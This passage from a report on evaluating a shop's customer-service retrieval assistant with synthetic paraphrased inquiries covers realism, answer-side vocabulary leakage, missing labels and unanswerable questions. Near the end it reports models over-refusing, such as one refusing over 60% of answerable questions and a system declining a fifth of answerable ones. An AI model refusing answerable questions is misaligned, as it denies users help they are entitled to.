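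Abu Onq and colleagues also tested whether a model could reproduce each participant's queries. They measured how similar the generated and real queries were in meaning, and how much they differed in the mix of new words they introduced, such as abbreviations, misspellings and extra conditions. A difference of 0 would mean identical proportions.

| Information given to the model about the person | Similarity to the person's queries | Difference in kinds of new words |
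|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| Age, gender and language | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Interview transcript | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.68 | 0.31 |

The researchers acknowledge that the interview transcripts may have had an unfair advantage, because participants had discussed their queries in the interviews and could have revealed some of the wording. This possible advantage doesn't affect the weak result for age, gender and language alone. That result suggests that a prompt such as "write as a woman over 50" is a poor substitute for evidence about how particular customers write.

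### Measuring resemblance

A shop can check its paraphrases by comparing them with real inquiries that it didn't use as seeds. *Validating Search Query Simulations* (Kruff, Bernard and Schaer, 2026) analyses 24 papers that compared simulated search queries with real ones, and sorts their methods into two groups. Tests of *indistinguishability* check whether the simulated queries look real. They compare length, vocabulary, reading difficulty and meaning, or have participants guess which queries people wrote. Tests of *performance approximation* check whether the simulated queries have the same effect on a search system as real ones, by comparing the system's scores, the documents it returns or the ranking of several systems.

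Suppose the search returns five articles for a real inquiry and five for a paraphrase, and three articles are in both lists. The lists contain seven different articles, so their overlap is 3/7, or 43%. Another measure, *rank-biased overlap*, also accounts for order, giving more weight to the top of the lists.

Kruff and colleagues calculated a range of these measures on four sets of simulated queries. The usual scores for search quality, such as precision and NDCG, correlated with one another at 0.77 on average, so reporting several of them adds little. Measures of similarity between the queries correlated with the overlap in search results at only 0.41 on average, so a paraphrase that reads much like a real inquiry may still return different articles. The researchers recommend using measures from both groups.

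Their four sets contained web, news and academic searches, not customer inquiries. Only one set, the user-profile variants by Alaofi and colleagues, consisted of rewordings of existing queries. The main finding probably applies to seeded paraphrases too, because replacing "parcel" with "package" barely changes the meaning but can reorder the results of a keyword search.

#### Queries that look different but find similar documents

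The 2023 study by Alaofi and colleagues shows how a set of synthetic queries can fail one test and do fairly well on the other. They gave GPT-3.5 the descriptions from *UQV100* and compared the queries it wrote from them with those of the crowdworkers. The model reproduced between 10.3% and 18.7% of the human queries, depending on the temperature and on how strictly they defined a match. The loosest definition ignored punctuation, word endings, common words and word order.

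Yet the two sets of queries found many of the same relevant documents. At a temperature of 1, the overlap was 71.1% for the top 100 results of each query but only 43.7% for the top ten, so the model's wording made more difference at the top of the list. The top-ten figure is more relevant to a customer assistant that passes five passages to its language model.

The low match rate is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a real person could still write a query that none of the crowdworkers wrote. People's own queries for the same need also retrieve quite different results, with an average rank-biased overlap of 0.20, compared with 0.22 to 0.24 for the model's queries. A paraphrase may therefore be realistic even if it retrieves different articles than one customer's message does, since another customer's message might do the same. The shop should first measure how much results vary between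 real messages about the same request, then check whether the paraphrases fall within that range.

#### Queries that look real but don't represent a real need

Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Generation of Long-Form Queries*, grouped existing short queries by topic and had models turn each group into one longer query. A person chose the best of four versions. The researchers then had GPT-5 rewrite some of these queries in the style of human-written ones from a 2006 search competition, and mixed them with the originals from that competition to make a set of 50. People mistook 44% of the generated queries for human ones. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the two kinds were hard to tell apart.

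The requests themselves are less convincing. One generated query asks what a community is in science, what makes a community "civilized", what grassroots organizations are and how communities contribute to nation-building. The researchers combined separate searches to make this query, and perhaps nobody ever wanted to know all of these things at once. An annotator who judges only whether the text sounds human has no reason to reject it. Seeded paraphrases avoid this fault if each starts from a single customer's message.

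Synthetic paraphrases can each sound like something a customer would write and still, as a set, fail to represent how customers write. If the model always writes "package" where many customers write "parcel", reading the paraphrases one at a time won't reveal that "parcel" is missing.

### The spread of wordings that models produce

The 2023 study also found that the human queries retrieved a wider variety of documents. The combined top ten results from each human query contained an average of 191 different documents per need, compared with 94 to 105 for the GPT-3.5 queries. Part of this gap arose because the model wrote fewer queries per need, but the human set also brought in new documents faster when the researchers added queries one at a time. In a test of a customer assistant, less variety would mean fewer chances to find wordings that lead the search to the wrong article.

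GPT-3.5 also needed guidance to match the length of the human queries. When the prompt specified an average word count and included one example description with its human queries, the model's queries averaged 4.7 to 6.0 words, close to the crowdworkers' average of 5.3. Without the example, it wrote long questions.

GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but later work found similar problems. *Query-Gen-LLM* (Zendel, Al Lawati and colleagues, 2025) describes five ways of getting queries from models for 12 information needs. In the first two, the researchers asked the model to act as a single English-speaking searcher and write one query per need, and they repeated the request 50 or 100 times. They dropped both methods because the queries had little variety in vocabulary and differed substantially from human queries. Every run of a prompt draws on the same probabilities, so 100 runs are not equivalent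 to asking 100 people.

For the three methods they kept, they built more variety into the prompt. In one, they asked for about 100 queries at once from "a diverse group of users". In another, they asked for 500 queries about a single need. In the last, they followed DataMorgana's approach and combined different levels of search skill and topic knowledge with different query types. But Abu Onq and colleagues, who reviewed earlier comparisons of this kind, describe persistent gaps between generated and human queries.

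A team also can't assume that a newer generator will produce more varied text. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares the variety of grammar and vocabulary in news text written by two generations of language models with that in opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* in 2023 and 2025. The newspaper's variety stayed stable, while the newer models wrote less varied text than the older ones, especially in vocabulary. News differs greatly from customer inquiries, and the models weren't being used to imitate many different writers, so the result can't predict how a new generator will write inquiries, but it is a reason to check before switching.

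These findings concern need-derived queries and news text. A seeded paraphrase starts from a real customer's sentence, which might preserve some unusual wording but could also keep all 20 paraphrases close to that sentence. A model may also make different customers' messages more alike. If one seed reads "says delivered, no parcel" and another runs to four rambling sentences, the model might turn both into tidy 15-word requests. Each paraphrase could be valid and close in meaning to its seed, while the test lost the shortest and longest messages.

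The shop can check for this by comparing the variation among its seeds with the variation among their paraphrases. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for Reddit posts and research papers that language models had rewritten. It applies Levene's test, a statistical test of whether two groups have the same variance, to measures of writing complexity. The shop could apply the same test to message length, using one paraphrase per seed because 20 rewordings of the same message aren't independent.

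Comparing vocabulary is even simpler. If the shop has 60 real messages about missing parcels, it can paraphrase 30 and keep the other 30 for checking. Those 30 might call the item a parcel, package, order, delivery or "my stuff", while the paraphrases use only the first two. The team can then add seeds with the missing words, or tell the model to use them.

### A comparison with real students' questions

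The most direct evidence about a working assistant comes from Kucia and Gawlik, who studied a chatbot for students at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. It answers questions about timetables, scholarships, courses and administrative procedures, so it is fairly close to a customer assistant. They generated 1,851 synthetic questions from documents, using the default settings of Gemini Notebook, Google's tool for working with document collections. For comparison, they surveyed students about questions the students had recently needed answered. After removing duplicates, they had 322 questions from 89 students.

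| | Document-derived questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 1,851 | 322 |
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Different sources needed | 165 | 53 |
| Questions that need the most common source | 5.5% | 25.3% |
| Questions about class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Questions about internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Not directly evaluable | 0% | 49% |
| Hit@5, three search systems | 82% to 90% | 53% to 55% |

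For the students, the two rows on sources and the row for Hit@5 cover only the 165 questions that the researchers could match to a page or document. (The synthetic questions also happen to come from 165 sources.)

The students' questions concentrated on a few topics. A quarter of their matched questions needed the academic calendar, whereas the generator spread its questions across the whole collection and wrote none in the calendar category. The students' questions may have been even more concentrated than this suggests, because the researchers removed duplicates, and the most common questions are the most likely to be repeated.

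The generated questions were also much longer. A typical one asked which administrative conditions a student has to fulfil before registering for the next semester, while students wrote "Session end date?" or "Timetable?" In a random pair of one generated question and one student question, the generated one would be longer more than nine times out of ten.

The other 157 student questions, 49% of the total, had no single source to use as a label. They needed personal details or live data, or were too ambiguous to match to one document. An assistant could resolve some of the ambiguous ones by asking what the student meant, so 49% slightly overstates the share of questions without an answer. But a test that contains only questions with a known source can't measure whether the assistant asks for clarification, refuses or hands over when it should. The most popular topics were the least likely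 to have a usable source. Only 47% of class-schedule questions and 30% of those about courses had one, while every question about the academic calendar did.

#### What the difference in scores means

Hit@5 was 29 to 37 percentage points lower on the students' questions than on the synthetic ones, depending on the search system. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 synthetic questions, and the best system never scored below 82.4%, so the smaller number of student questions doesn't explain the drop. Topic doesn't fully explain it either, because the drop remained significant after they controlled for category. Hit@5 fell in six of the seven largest categories that both sets shared. Class schedules were the exception, because a word like "timetable" easily matches the main schedule page.

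Labelling may account for some of the drop. One person labelled each student question, usually with a single source. If the answer to "Session end date?" appears on two pages, a search that finds only the unlabelled page counts as a failure. A long generated question is less likely to have this problem because it contains more detail about the page it came from.

Even the scores on the students' questions are hard to interpret. A system that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have a Hit@5 of 54.5% on the students' questions, equal to the best of the three real systems, and 23.3% on the synthetic questions. This fixed list has an advantage because its pages are chosen using the same questions it is scored on. Still, the comparison shows how much a few popular pages can contribute to a Hit@5 score. A shop can calculate the same baseline for its own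 test in a few minutes.

Kucia and Gawlik also conclude that the ranking of the search systems inverts, meaning that the best system on synthetic questions isn't the best on real ones. All three systems used the same embedding model. Two searched by embeddings alone, one with a ChromaDB database and the other with Qdrant, and the third combined embeddings with BM25. The student results below are question counts calculated from the published rates.

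| Search system | Hit@5, synthetic | Students' questions with a hit in the top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, ChromaDB | 82.0% | 53 of 165 | 76 | 87 | 95 | 0.33 |
| Embeddings, Qdrant | 84.9% | 52 of 165 | 82 | 90 | 96 | 1.57 |
| Hybrid, Qdrant | 89.6% | 53 of 165 | 76 | 87 | 95 | 2.70 |

On the students' questions, embedding search with Qdrant beats hybrid search by 54.5% to 52.7% at a cutoff of five, a difference of three questions. If the two systems were equally good and differed on only those three questions, all three would favour the same system a quarter of the time by chance. If they differed on more questions, with some going each way, the evidence that embedding search is better would be even weaker.

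The result also depends on the cutoff. At a cutoff of one, hybrid search is ahead by one question. At three, embedding search leads by six, which would be fairly strong evidence if hybrid search never succeeded on a question where embedding search failed. If hybrid search succeeded on one such question and the reverse happened on seven, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The questions also aren't fully independent, because they come from only 89 students. Hybrid search and ChromaDB have identical student scores at every cutoff, which is surprising for two systems that work differently and would be worth checking.

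Hybrid search's lead of nearly five points over embedding search on the same database disappeared in the sample of real questions, but the evidence doesn't establish that the ranking reversed. Kucia and Gawlik attribute the change to question length, because BM25 has more words to match in a long question. Hybrid search also took 1.7 times as long as embedding search on the same database and eight times as long as ChromaDB, so choosing one of the faster systems was reasonable even without proof that it was more accurate.

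#### What would carry over to paraphrases

If the researchers had paraphrased the students' 322 questions instead of generating new ones from documents, several of the differences in the first table would have disappeared. With an equal number of paraphrases per question, the class schedule would still have accounted for 27% of the test, and 49% would still have had no usable source. Only the length of the questions could have changed. A model asked to reword "Timetable?" is likely to write a full sentence, such as "Where can I find my class timetable?", so the paraphrases could be closer in length to the synthetic questions.

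The gap of 29 to 37 points therefore shouldn't be used to adjust scores from seeded paraphrases, because it combines differences in requests, sources and wording, and comes from one generator with default settings. A generator that lets the team set the length and mix of topics, such as DataMorgana, might have produced questions closer to the students', but only if the team already knew what students ask.

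### Whether real inquiries are short

The students' short questions don't establish that synthetic inquiries are too long or that a shop should shorten them. The students were filling in a survey, and Kucia and Gawlik point out that people put less effort into a survey than into a conversation with an assistant. The *UQV100* queries are also short, but their writers were imagining a web search.

People write differently when they know they are addressing a chatbot. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation*, Wazzan, MacNeil and Souvenir (2024) randomly assigned 60 people to use either the Bing search engine or Bing Chat to work out where street scenes were. Queries averaged 4.19 words in the search engine and 6.06 in the chatbot. Questions made up 17% of the search-engine queries and 73% of the chatbot queries. Because the assignment was random, the tool probably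 caused the difference. However, participants had only two minutes per scene, which left little time to write a long message to either tool.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports much longer messages in about 24,000 conversations collected on a public website where people compare language models that can search the web. The prompts averaged 57.1 words, but length varied widely by type of request. Simple factual lookups, 19.3% of prompts, averaged 17.2 words, and the rest averaged 66.7. Requests to process a text were the longest, averaging 85.1 words, while requests for an explanation averaged 24.7.

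| Setting | Average length in words |
|---|---|
| Search engine, location task (Wazzan and colleagues) | 4.2 |
| Crowdworkers' web queries (*UQV100*) | 5.3 |
| Chatbot, location task (Wazzan and colleagues) | 6.1 |
| Students' survey answers (Kucia and Gawlik) | 6.8 |
| Document-derived questions (Kucia and Gawlik) | 15.7 |
| Factual lookups in a chatbot (Miroyan and colleagues) | 17.2 |
| All prompts to a chatbot with web search (Miroyan and colleagues) | 57.1 |

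The document-derived questions are more than twice as long as the students' survey answers but slightly shorter than the factual lookups in *Search Arena*. The synthetic set could therefore look much too wordy or about right, depending on the comparison. Neither comparison shows what a shop's customers write. People who visit a website to compare AI models may write longer prompts than people who want to find a parcel, and many of the requests they make there, such as analysing a market or writing a text, have no equivalent in customer service.

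Synthetic inquiries should be compared with messages from the channel where customers will use the assistant. Customers probably type messages like "parcel not arrived" into a search box on a help page, write something closer to a question in a chat window, and have room to explain the whole problem in a contact form. A shop that takes its seeds from email and launches the assistant in a chat window may be testing it on messages that are too long, even though every seed is real. Paraphrasing can partly correct this if the prompt specifies a typical length for the new channel. But cutting a long complaint to six words may also remove a date or a condition that determines the answer, so the paraphrase needs to be checked against the label again.

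In chat, customers also split inquiries into several messages. In *Search Arena*, 22.4% of conversations had more than one turn, and the later messages were typically clarifications or follow-up questions. A customer might first write "parcel missing" and add "it says delivered" only after the assistant asks. If the shop's seeds are complete emails, every paraphrase will contain both facts, so the test won't check whether the assistant asks for the second one.

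Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions from the intended users before launch, which is enough to detect large mismatches with the synthetic inquiries. If 30 of 100 randomly sampled inquiries, each from a different person, have no answer in the help articles, the share among all intended users is probably between about 21% and 39%. A paraphrased test with no unanswerable questions would then be clearly unrepresentative. The sample would also show whether customers typically write six words or sixty, but it would probably miss most requests that only one customer in a thousand makes.

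## Questions that contain knowledge the customer would not have

If a synthetic inquiry contains something the customer has yet to find out, no customer would send it, even if its request and length are realistic. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) describe such a question as crossing an *information boundary*. People who haven't seen the answer can draw only on their own situation and prior knowledge, so they can't use a term that occurs only in the answer.

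Suppose the shop's article on missing parcels ends with this sentence: "If the package is still missing after 48 hours, customer service can initiate a carrier trace for a misdelivered consignment." A customer who has seen only the tracking page writes "My parcel says delivered but I never got it". A generator given the article might produce "How do I initiate a carrier trace for a misdelivered consignment?" Few customers would ask this, because most don't know that carriers run traces and those who do hardly need the article.

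A question in plain words can also contain knowledge the customer would not have, like the earlier document-derived question about how long to wait before contacting customer service. Customers differ in what they know. Someone who runs a warehouse may well write "consignment", and someone who opens the chat from the bottom of the help article may have just read about traces.

### The effect of shared words on search

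Without common words such as "my" and "how", each message has five words. Of the customer's words ("parcel", "says", "delivered", "never" and "got"), only "delivered" appears in the article. All five of the generated question's words ("initiate", "carrier", "trace", "misdelivered" and "consignment") appear there.

Trade terms are usually rare, so BM25 gives them a lot of weight. In the earlier example with 500 articles, the right article scored 1.53 points for the customer's message, while an article about parcel shops scored 3.24. If each of the five trade words occurs once in the right article and in four other articles, each adds 2.37 points, for a total of 11.8. The assistant would pass the test item but still retrieve the parcel shop article for the customer's message.

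Embedding search depends less on exact words but still benefits from them. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested embedding models on pairs of documents that both contained the answer and differed only in the spelling of a name. For "When was Seyhun born?", the models scored the document with "Seyhun" higher than the one with "Seyhoun". The experiment used fairly old models and tested names rather than trade terms.

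In *FormBench*, Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch (2026) tested newer models on questions generated from chemical patents. They had GPT-4o reword 1,500 of the questions in up to three rounds so that each shared fewer words with its source passage. The share of a question's vocabulary that also occurred in the passage, with rare words given more weight, fell from 69% to 26%. BM25's NDCG@10 fell by 77%, and the scores of six embedding models fell by 43% to 52%. A seventh had scored almost zero on the original questions. A single ordinary rewrite lowered BM25's score by 22% and the six embedding models' scores by 7% to 10%.

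Nobody has checked whether the rewritten questions kept their meaning, so some of these losses may come from missing information. But missing information should hurt both kinds of search, so BM25's larger fall is good evidence that shared words had raised its score.

People who write questions with the answer in front of them also borrow its words. Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) collected the questions for *TyDi QA* from people who didn't yet know the answers, and explain that such writers aren't primed to use an answer's vocabulary and grammar. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) compares a system using BM25 with one using learned embeddings on both kinds of question. On SQuAD, whose writers could see the source paragraph, the BM25 system answered 33.2% of questions correctly and the embedding system 20.2%. On three sets of questions from people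 who were looking for information, the embedding system led by 7 to 19 points. Shared words explain only part of this reversal, because the question sets differ in other ways and SQuAD's questions came from only 536 documents, which also hurt the embedding system.

Generated questions sometimes share fewer words with the source than real ones do. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied an assistant for the Danish National Encyclopedia, whose users mostly type short topic names such as "Human anatomy" (in Danish). GPT-5.2 wrote questions from the articles, and another model rewrote them as keyword phrases. On real queries, HyDE, which searches with an imaginary answer, found sources for 14 percentage points more queries than ordinary hybrid search. On the synthetic keyword phrases, its lead was 33 points. Hussain and Nielbo attribute this to the broader vocabulary of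 the generated queries, which overlapped less with the articles and so made hybrid search look worse than it was. The same could happen at a shop whose customers type exact product names. In Kucia and Gawlik's student chatbot study, by contrast, adding BM25 helped only with the generated questions.

### The risk in each kind of synthetic question

Document-derived questions carry the highest risk because the generator has the article in its prompt. Some researchers try to limit how much wording it borrows. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026), a project that generates training questions, used a prompt that ruled out names and rare words from the source, and the measured rate of leaked names was 1.7% to 6.4%. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) describes filters for copied word sequences, followed by a paraphrasing step, and reports as a check that BM25 rarely ranked a correct passage first.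 These methods remove copied words, but they would not catch a question about the waiting period.

With need-derived questions, the generator never receives the article, but its training data may have covered the subject. A model trained on thousands of shipping policies can produce the term "carrier trace" without this shop's article, but not terms that only this shop uses, such as an invented name for a refund scheme.

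Seeded paraphrases should carry the lowest risk, because the seed contains only what a customer knew. However, if a team puts the help article in the prompt to keep the correct answer the same, the model may copy the article's terms. The model may also replace the customer's words with trade vocabulary from its training data, especially if the prompt asks for a formal or expert style. "My parcel says delivered but I never got it" could become "My consignment has been misdelivered", which also adds a claim about what went wrong. The shop can avoid the first problem by leaving the article out of the generator's prompt and using it only to check the results.

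### How often models supply answer-side terms

Ma and colleagues measured the problem in need-derived queries. Eight language models wrote 77,004 search queries for the 100 descriptions in *UQV100*, for comparison with the crowdworkers' queries. The researchers used five prompts:

- a plain prompt, with only the description;
- an expert prompt, which asked the model to write as a specialist;
- a restrictive prompt, with an instruction and an example telling the model to avoid ideas that the description didn't support;
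- two prompts that deliberately crossed the boundary, one with excerpts from relevant documents and the other with ten characteristic terms from them.

A program then split every query into *concepts*, such as names, phrases and single content words, and looked for where each one came from. The last column gives invented examples of the rules applied to the parcel inquiry.

| Origin of the concept | Rule | Parcel example |
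|---|---|---|
| Description | The description contains it or a close paraphrase | "delivered" |
| Common human wording | At least 10% of the people who wrote queries for this need used it | "parcel" |
| Rare human wording | Somebody used it, but fewer than 10% did | "nicked" |
| Possible answer-side knowledge | Nobody used it and the description lacks it, but at least two relevant documents contain it and it is among their 200 most characteristic terms | "carrier trace" |

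The program set generic words aside and left concepts unassigned if they fitted no rule. One of the study's example descriptions is about a friend who may have caught mad cow disease on a trip to the UK. A person with that worry might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". A model wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", which includes medical terms that none of the human writers used.

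The program flagged 7.40% of all non-generic concepts as possible answer-side knowledge, and it flagged at least one concept in 97 of the 100 topics. That 7.40% is an average across five prompts. The rate was 8.02% for the prompt with document excerpts and 10.16% for the prompt with document terms, and it averaged about 6.2% for the other three.

| Prompt without documents | Concepts flagged | Queries with at least one flagged concept |
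|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.84% | 33.5% |
| Expert | 5.60% | 41.5% |
| Restrictive | 6.28% | 20.7% |

The expert prompt had the lowest share of flagged concepts but the highest share of affected queries, because its queries were longer (17.9 tokens on average, compared with 12.2 for the plain prompt). A longer query was more likely to contain a flagged term, but that term made up a smaller part of it. The share of affected queries is the more relevant measure for a shop that discards whole test items.

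With the restrictive prompt, one query in five still contained a flagged concept. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports a similar limit in a different task, where models had to write without revealing a secret word. Instructions to hide the word reduced the leakage but didn't end it. Short jokes revealed almost nothing, however, so a short inquiry may give a model less room to leak information than a story does.

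The topic accounted for about 67% of the variation in the share of concepts flagged, while the prompt and the model each accounted for less than 1%. The share ranged from 0% to 17.2% across topics. If customer requests vary as much, a shop could have almost no trouble with questions about opening hours but a lot with questions about customs charges or warranties, so it should check each type of request separately.

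These rates don't transfer directly to seeded paraphrases, which Ma and colleagues didn't test. A model that starts from a customer's sentence has to supply fewer words of its own. The topics were also public, and the models had probably seen them in training. This may explain why adding document excerpts to the plain prompt raised the flagged share by only about one percentage point. For a shop with its own policies and terms, including the article in the prompt could make a much larger difference.

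#### Selecting cleaner queries

Ma and colleagues got better results by choosing among finished queries. For each topic, they took the 455 to 770 candidates from the three prompts without documents and selected the one with the fewest flagged concepts. The selected query had no flagged concepts for 99 of the 100 topics, and five candidates per topic were enough to reach 95%. For the remaining topic, they got a clean query by giving the models a list of words to avoid.

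This 99% shows that clean candidates exist, but not that the selected queries are realistic, because the same program selected and scored them. Selection also lowered NDCG@10 from 0.176 for randomly chosen queries to 0.157. It recovered to 0.174 when the researchers also required a reasonable share of common human wording. But that requirement favours typical wordings, and a test of paraphrases needs some unusual ones. A shop that wants 20 paraphrases per seed would also need many more clean candidates than a study that selects one query per topic.

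### What the flag catches and what it misses

Three people checked 220 of the flagged concepts. They saw the description, the query and the concept, and decided where an ordinary person would have learned the concept before searching. They judged that 45.5% would have required research. This strict confirmation rate fell short of the 50% that the researchers had set in advance. Including concepts that a person might know from personal experience raises the rate to 68.2%. If the sample is typical, the true share of answer-side concepts is closer to 3.4% or 5.0% than to 7.40%.

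Matching errors made up 9.5% of the sample. For example, the program flagged "fistula treatment" although the description contained both words separately. The remaining 45.0% were terms that people could know from general knowledge or experience. Ma and colleagues argue that these are still suspicious because users would be more likely to come across them while browsing than to put them in a first search. That is plausible, but a term the user could know is much weaker evidence of a fault than a term that requires research.

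The flag also depends on how many people wrote queries. The median topic had 77 human query variants. If 1% of people would use a certain word, it would be missing from 77 independent queries 46% of the time (0.99⁷⁷), and the program could then flag a word that people do use, though rarely. The program can also miss knowledge the customer would not have when it is phrased in everyday language, as in the question about how long to wait.

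### Why flagged terms hardly change the overall score

Ma and colleagues deleted the flagged terms from 14,755 queries to see whether they helped search. The average NDCG@10 fell by 0.066, significantly more than when they deleted the same number of other content words. The score fell from 0.165 to 0.117 for queries with one flagged concept, and from 0.208 to 0.116 for those with two or more. Replacing the terms with equally rare words from human queries recovered part of the loss. Answer-side terms can therefore improve the search results for an individual query.

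Across all queries, the flagged share explains very little of the variation in NDCG@10. Adding it to a statistical model that predicts each query's NDCG@10 raised the explained variance from 0.9% to 2.1%, and the gain stayed below 2 percentage points for all the search systems tested.

These results are compatible because most queries have no flagged terms. About 32% of the queries from the three prompts without documents had one. If the terms raise each affected query's score by 0.066, the average over all queries rises by only about 0.021. The true effect may be smaller, since deleting words can leave a query incomplete. But adding a flagged term to queries that had none lowered their scores slightly.

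A team therefore shouldn't assume that a high test score comes from leaked terms, or that removing them will make the score accurate. Leaked terms could still inflate the score for one kind of request. If all the trade terms are in the paraphrases about missing parcels, for example, the score for those may be far too high while the overall average barely changes.

### Scores lowered by documents nobody judged

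In this study, generated queries scored lower than human ones on NDCG@10, although they might be expected to score higher if answer-side terms help search. The main reason seems to be missing relevance judgments. People had judged the relevance of only some of the documents, and *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation* (Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin, 2024) explains that standard scoring treats every unjudged document as irrelevant, even if it contains a perfect answer.

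The table shows the BM25 results. *Bpref* is a score designed for incomplete judgments, which uses only the documents that somebody has judged.

| Source of the queries | Top ten results that people had judged | NDCG@10 | Bpref |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 0.203 | 0.169 |
| Models, restrictive prompt | 74% | 0.180 | 0.192 |
| Models, plain prompt | 59% | 0.161 | 0.213 |
| Models, expert prompt | 47% | 0.140 | 0.214 |

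The human queries score highest on NDCG@10 but lowest on bpref. Ma and colleagues conclude that the generated queries found relevant documents that nobody had judged. But when they reordered the BM25 results with a reranker, the human queries had the highest bpref too. The reversal between the two metrics is therefore good evidence that the NDCG@10 comparison is unfair, but it doesn't establish that the generated queries were better, which would require someone to judge the unjudged documents.

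Missing judgments can also affect comparisons between search systems. In *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), synthetic queries with human judgments ranked systems much as real queries did, with a Kendall's τ of 0.815. With only sparse judgments, τ was 0.157.

A shop has the same problem if its source labels are incomplete. Suppose it has an older article on missing items that gives the same advice as the labelled one. A paraphrase that uses the words "missing item" leads the search to the older article, and the assistant answers correctly, but the test records a search failure. If this happens with 8 of 100 paraphrases, a measured Hit@5 of 72% should be 80%. Real inquiries can have this problem too, but it may be worse for paraphrases if the team found the correct articles by searching with the seeds' wording. The team can fix it by reading the top five results for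 each apparent failure and labelling any article that contains the answer as a correct source.

### Using a model to screen for the fault

Language models may be poor substitutes for human annotators in deciding which terms a customer could know, although they would be cheaper. Ma and colleagues gave six models the same task as the human annotators and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa reached 0.791 between models but was only 0.21 to 0.37 between models and people. Of the concepts that people said required research, the models classified 16% to 32% as common knowledge, seemingly because the information was already available to the models.

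Adding a second model as a judge is therefore unlikely to help much, because the two would often make the same mistake. Their agreement could even give the team false confidence. Other research suggests that models are poor judges of what people know or accept. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) compared models with 2,046 people on 4,407 everyday statements. The models' estimates of how far a statement is common sense correlated at most 0.43 with the human results, which had a reliability of 0.60. Those statements were mostly general claims and sayings, so the result is only indirect evidence about trade vocabulary.

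Asking a model, in the role of the customer, whether it knows something isn't a sufficient check. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told models to play people who had never heard of certain real products and organisations. Asked 96 questions each, two models never claimed to know one. But in a separate test with five models, the simulated people rated well-regarded real items 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented items with similar names. The real names may have sounded better, although the researchers tried to match them. A model playing a parcel customer might likewise deny knowing what a carrier trace is and still write a question that depends on that knowledge.

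Comparing paraphrases with real messages avoids relying on a model to judge what customers know. For each paraphrase, a script can list the words it shares with the labelled help article that do not appear in the seed, any other customer's message, or the emails and tracking pages that customers see. For the parcel inquiry, the list would include "carrier", "trace" and "consignment", but not "package" if even one customer had used it. A person should then read the flagged paraphrases, because a small file of messages will lack some ordinary words, and a sample of the rest, to catch questions that assume a 48-hour wait without using any listed words.

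## Why a synthetic test can score an assistant too high or too low

A synthetic question that borrows words from the help article can raise the assistant's score on that question. Other faults can raise or lower the score of the whole test.

| Fault | Usual effect on the score | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Every question has an answer in the documents | Too high | Sort a random sample of real inquiries into answerable and unanswerable |
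| The seeds are clear, resolved tickets | Too high | Run the assistant on a random sample of all tickets |
| The paraphrases use words from the answer | Too high | Compare them with customers' own words |
| One model writes the questions, answers them and grades the answers | Usually too high | Change one role at a time |
| Developers tune the assistant on the same paraphrases | Too high | Test it on seeds they have never seen |
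| Rewording has broken the label | Too low | Reread a sample of failures against the label |
| The paraphrases have more errors or odder style than real inquiries | Too low | Count errors in real messages and score each style separately |
| The label leaves out correct answers | Too low | Read the sources and answers behind a sample of failures |

### Inquiries that the documents can't answer

Suppose the shop's assistant answers 90% of answerable inquiries correctly. When the help articles contain no answer, it should decline or hand over to a human, and it does so 40% of the time. It scores 90% on a test made only of answerable inquiries. But if 30% of customers' inquiries are unanswerable, it handles 75% of all inquiries correctly (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40%).

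In general, if *u* is the share of unanswerable inquiries, *a* the accuracy on answerable ones and *d* the share of unanswerable ones that the assistant correctly declines, then

$$\text{true accuracy}=(1-u)\,a+u\,d\qquad\qquad\text{overstatement}=u\,(a-d)$$

The overstatement here is 0.3 × 50, or 15 points. It would be 24.5 points if *u* were 49%, the share of students' questions that had no usable source in Kucia and Gawlik's study.

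A test with only answerable inquiries can score a very cautious assistant too low. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on 100 questions about Korean policy reports, ten of them unanswerable. A plain retrieval-augmented system refused the unanswerable questions but also about a fifth of the answerable ones. If 30% of inquiries were unanswerable, and an assistant like this declined all of those and answered 75% of the rest correctly, its true accuracy would be 82.5%, but the answerable-only test would give it 75%.

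Few models seem to do well at both refusing unanswerable questions and answering the rest. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered answerable questions and their passages so that the answer was missing, contradictory or otherwise unusable. The best model refused correctly in 73.0% of cases with one document and 47.4% with several. The scoring was stricter than a shop needs, because a refusal counted only if the model also gave the right reason. GPT-4o almost always refused when it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

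A test with only answerable inquiries can also lead developers to build a worse assistant. If they remove the instruction to decline when unsure, the test score might rise from 90% to 92% while correct refusals fall from 40% to 10%. True accuracy would then drop from 75% to 67.4%.

Testers also have to decide how to score partial refusals. The more elaborate system that Khoeurn and colleagues built often hedged on unanswerable questions, giving related information along with a statement that evidence was missing, so they recorded refusals, hedges and answers separately. A shop could do the same, since a hedge that ends with a guess about a refund may be as harmful as a wrong answer.

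### Seeds from clear, resolved tickets

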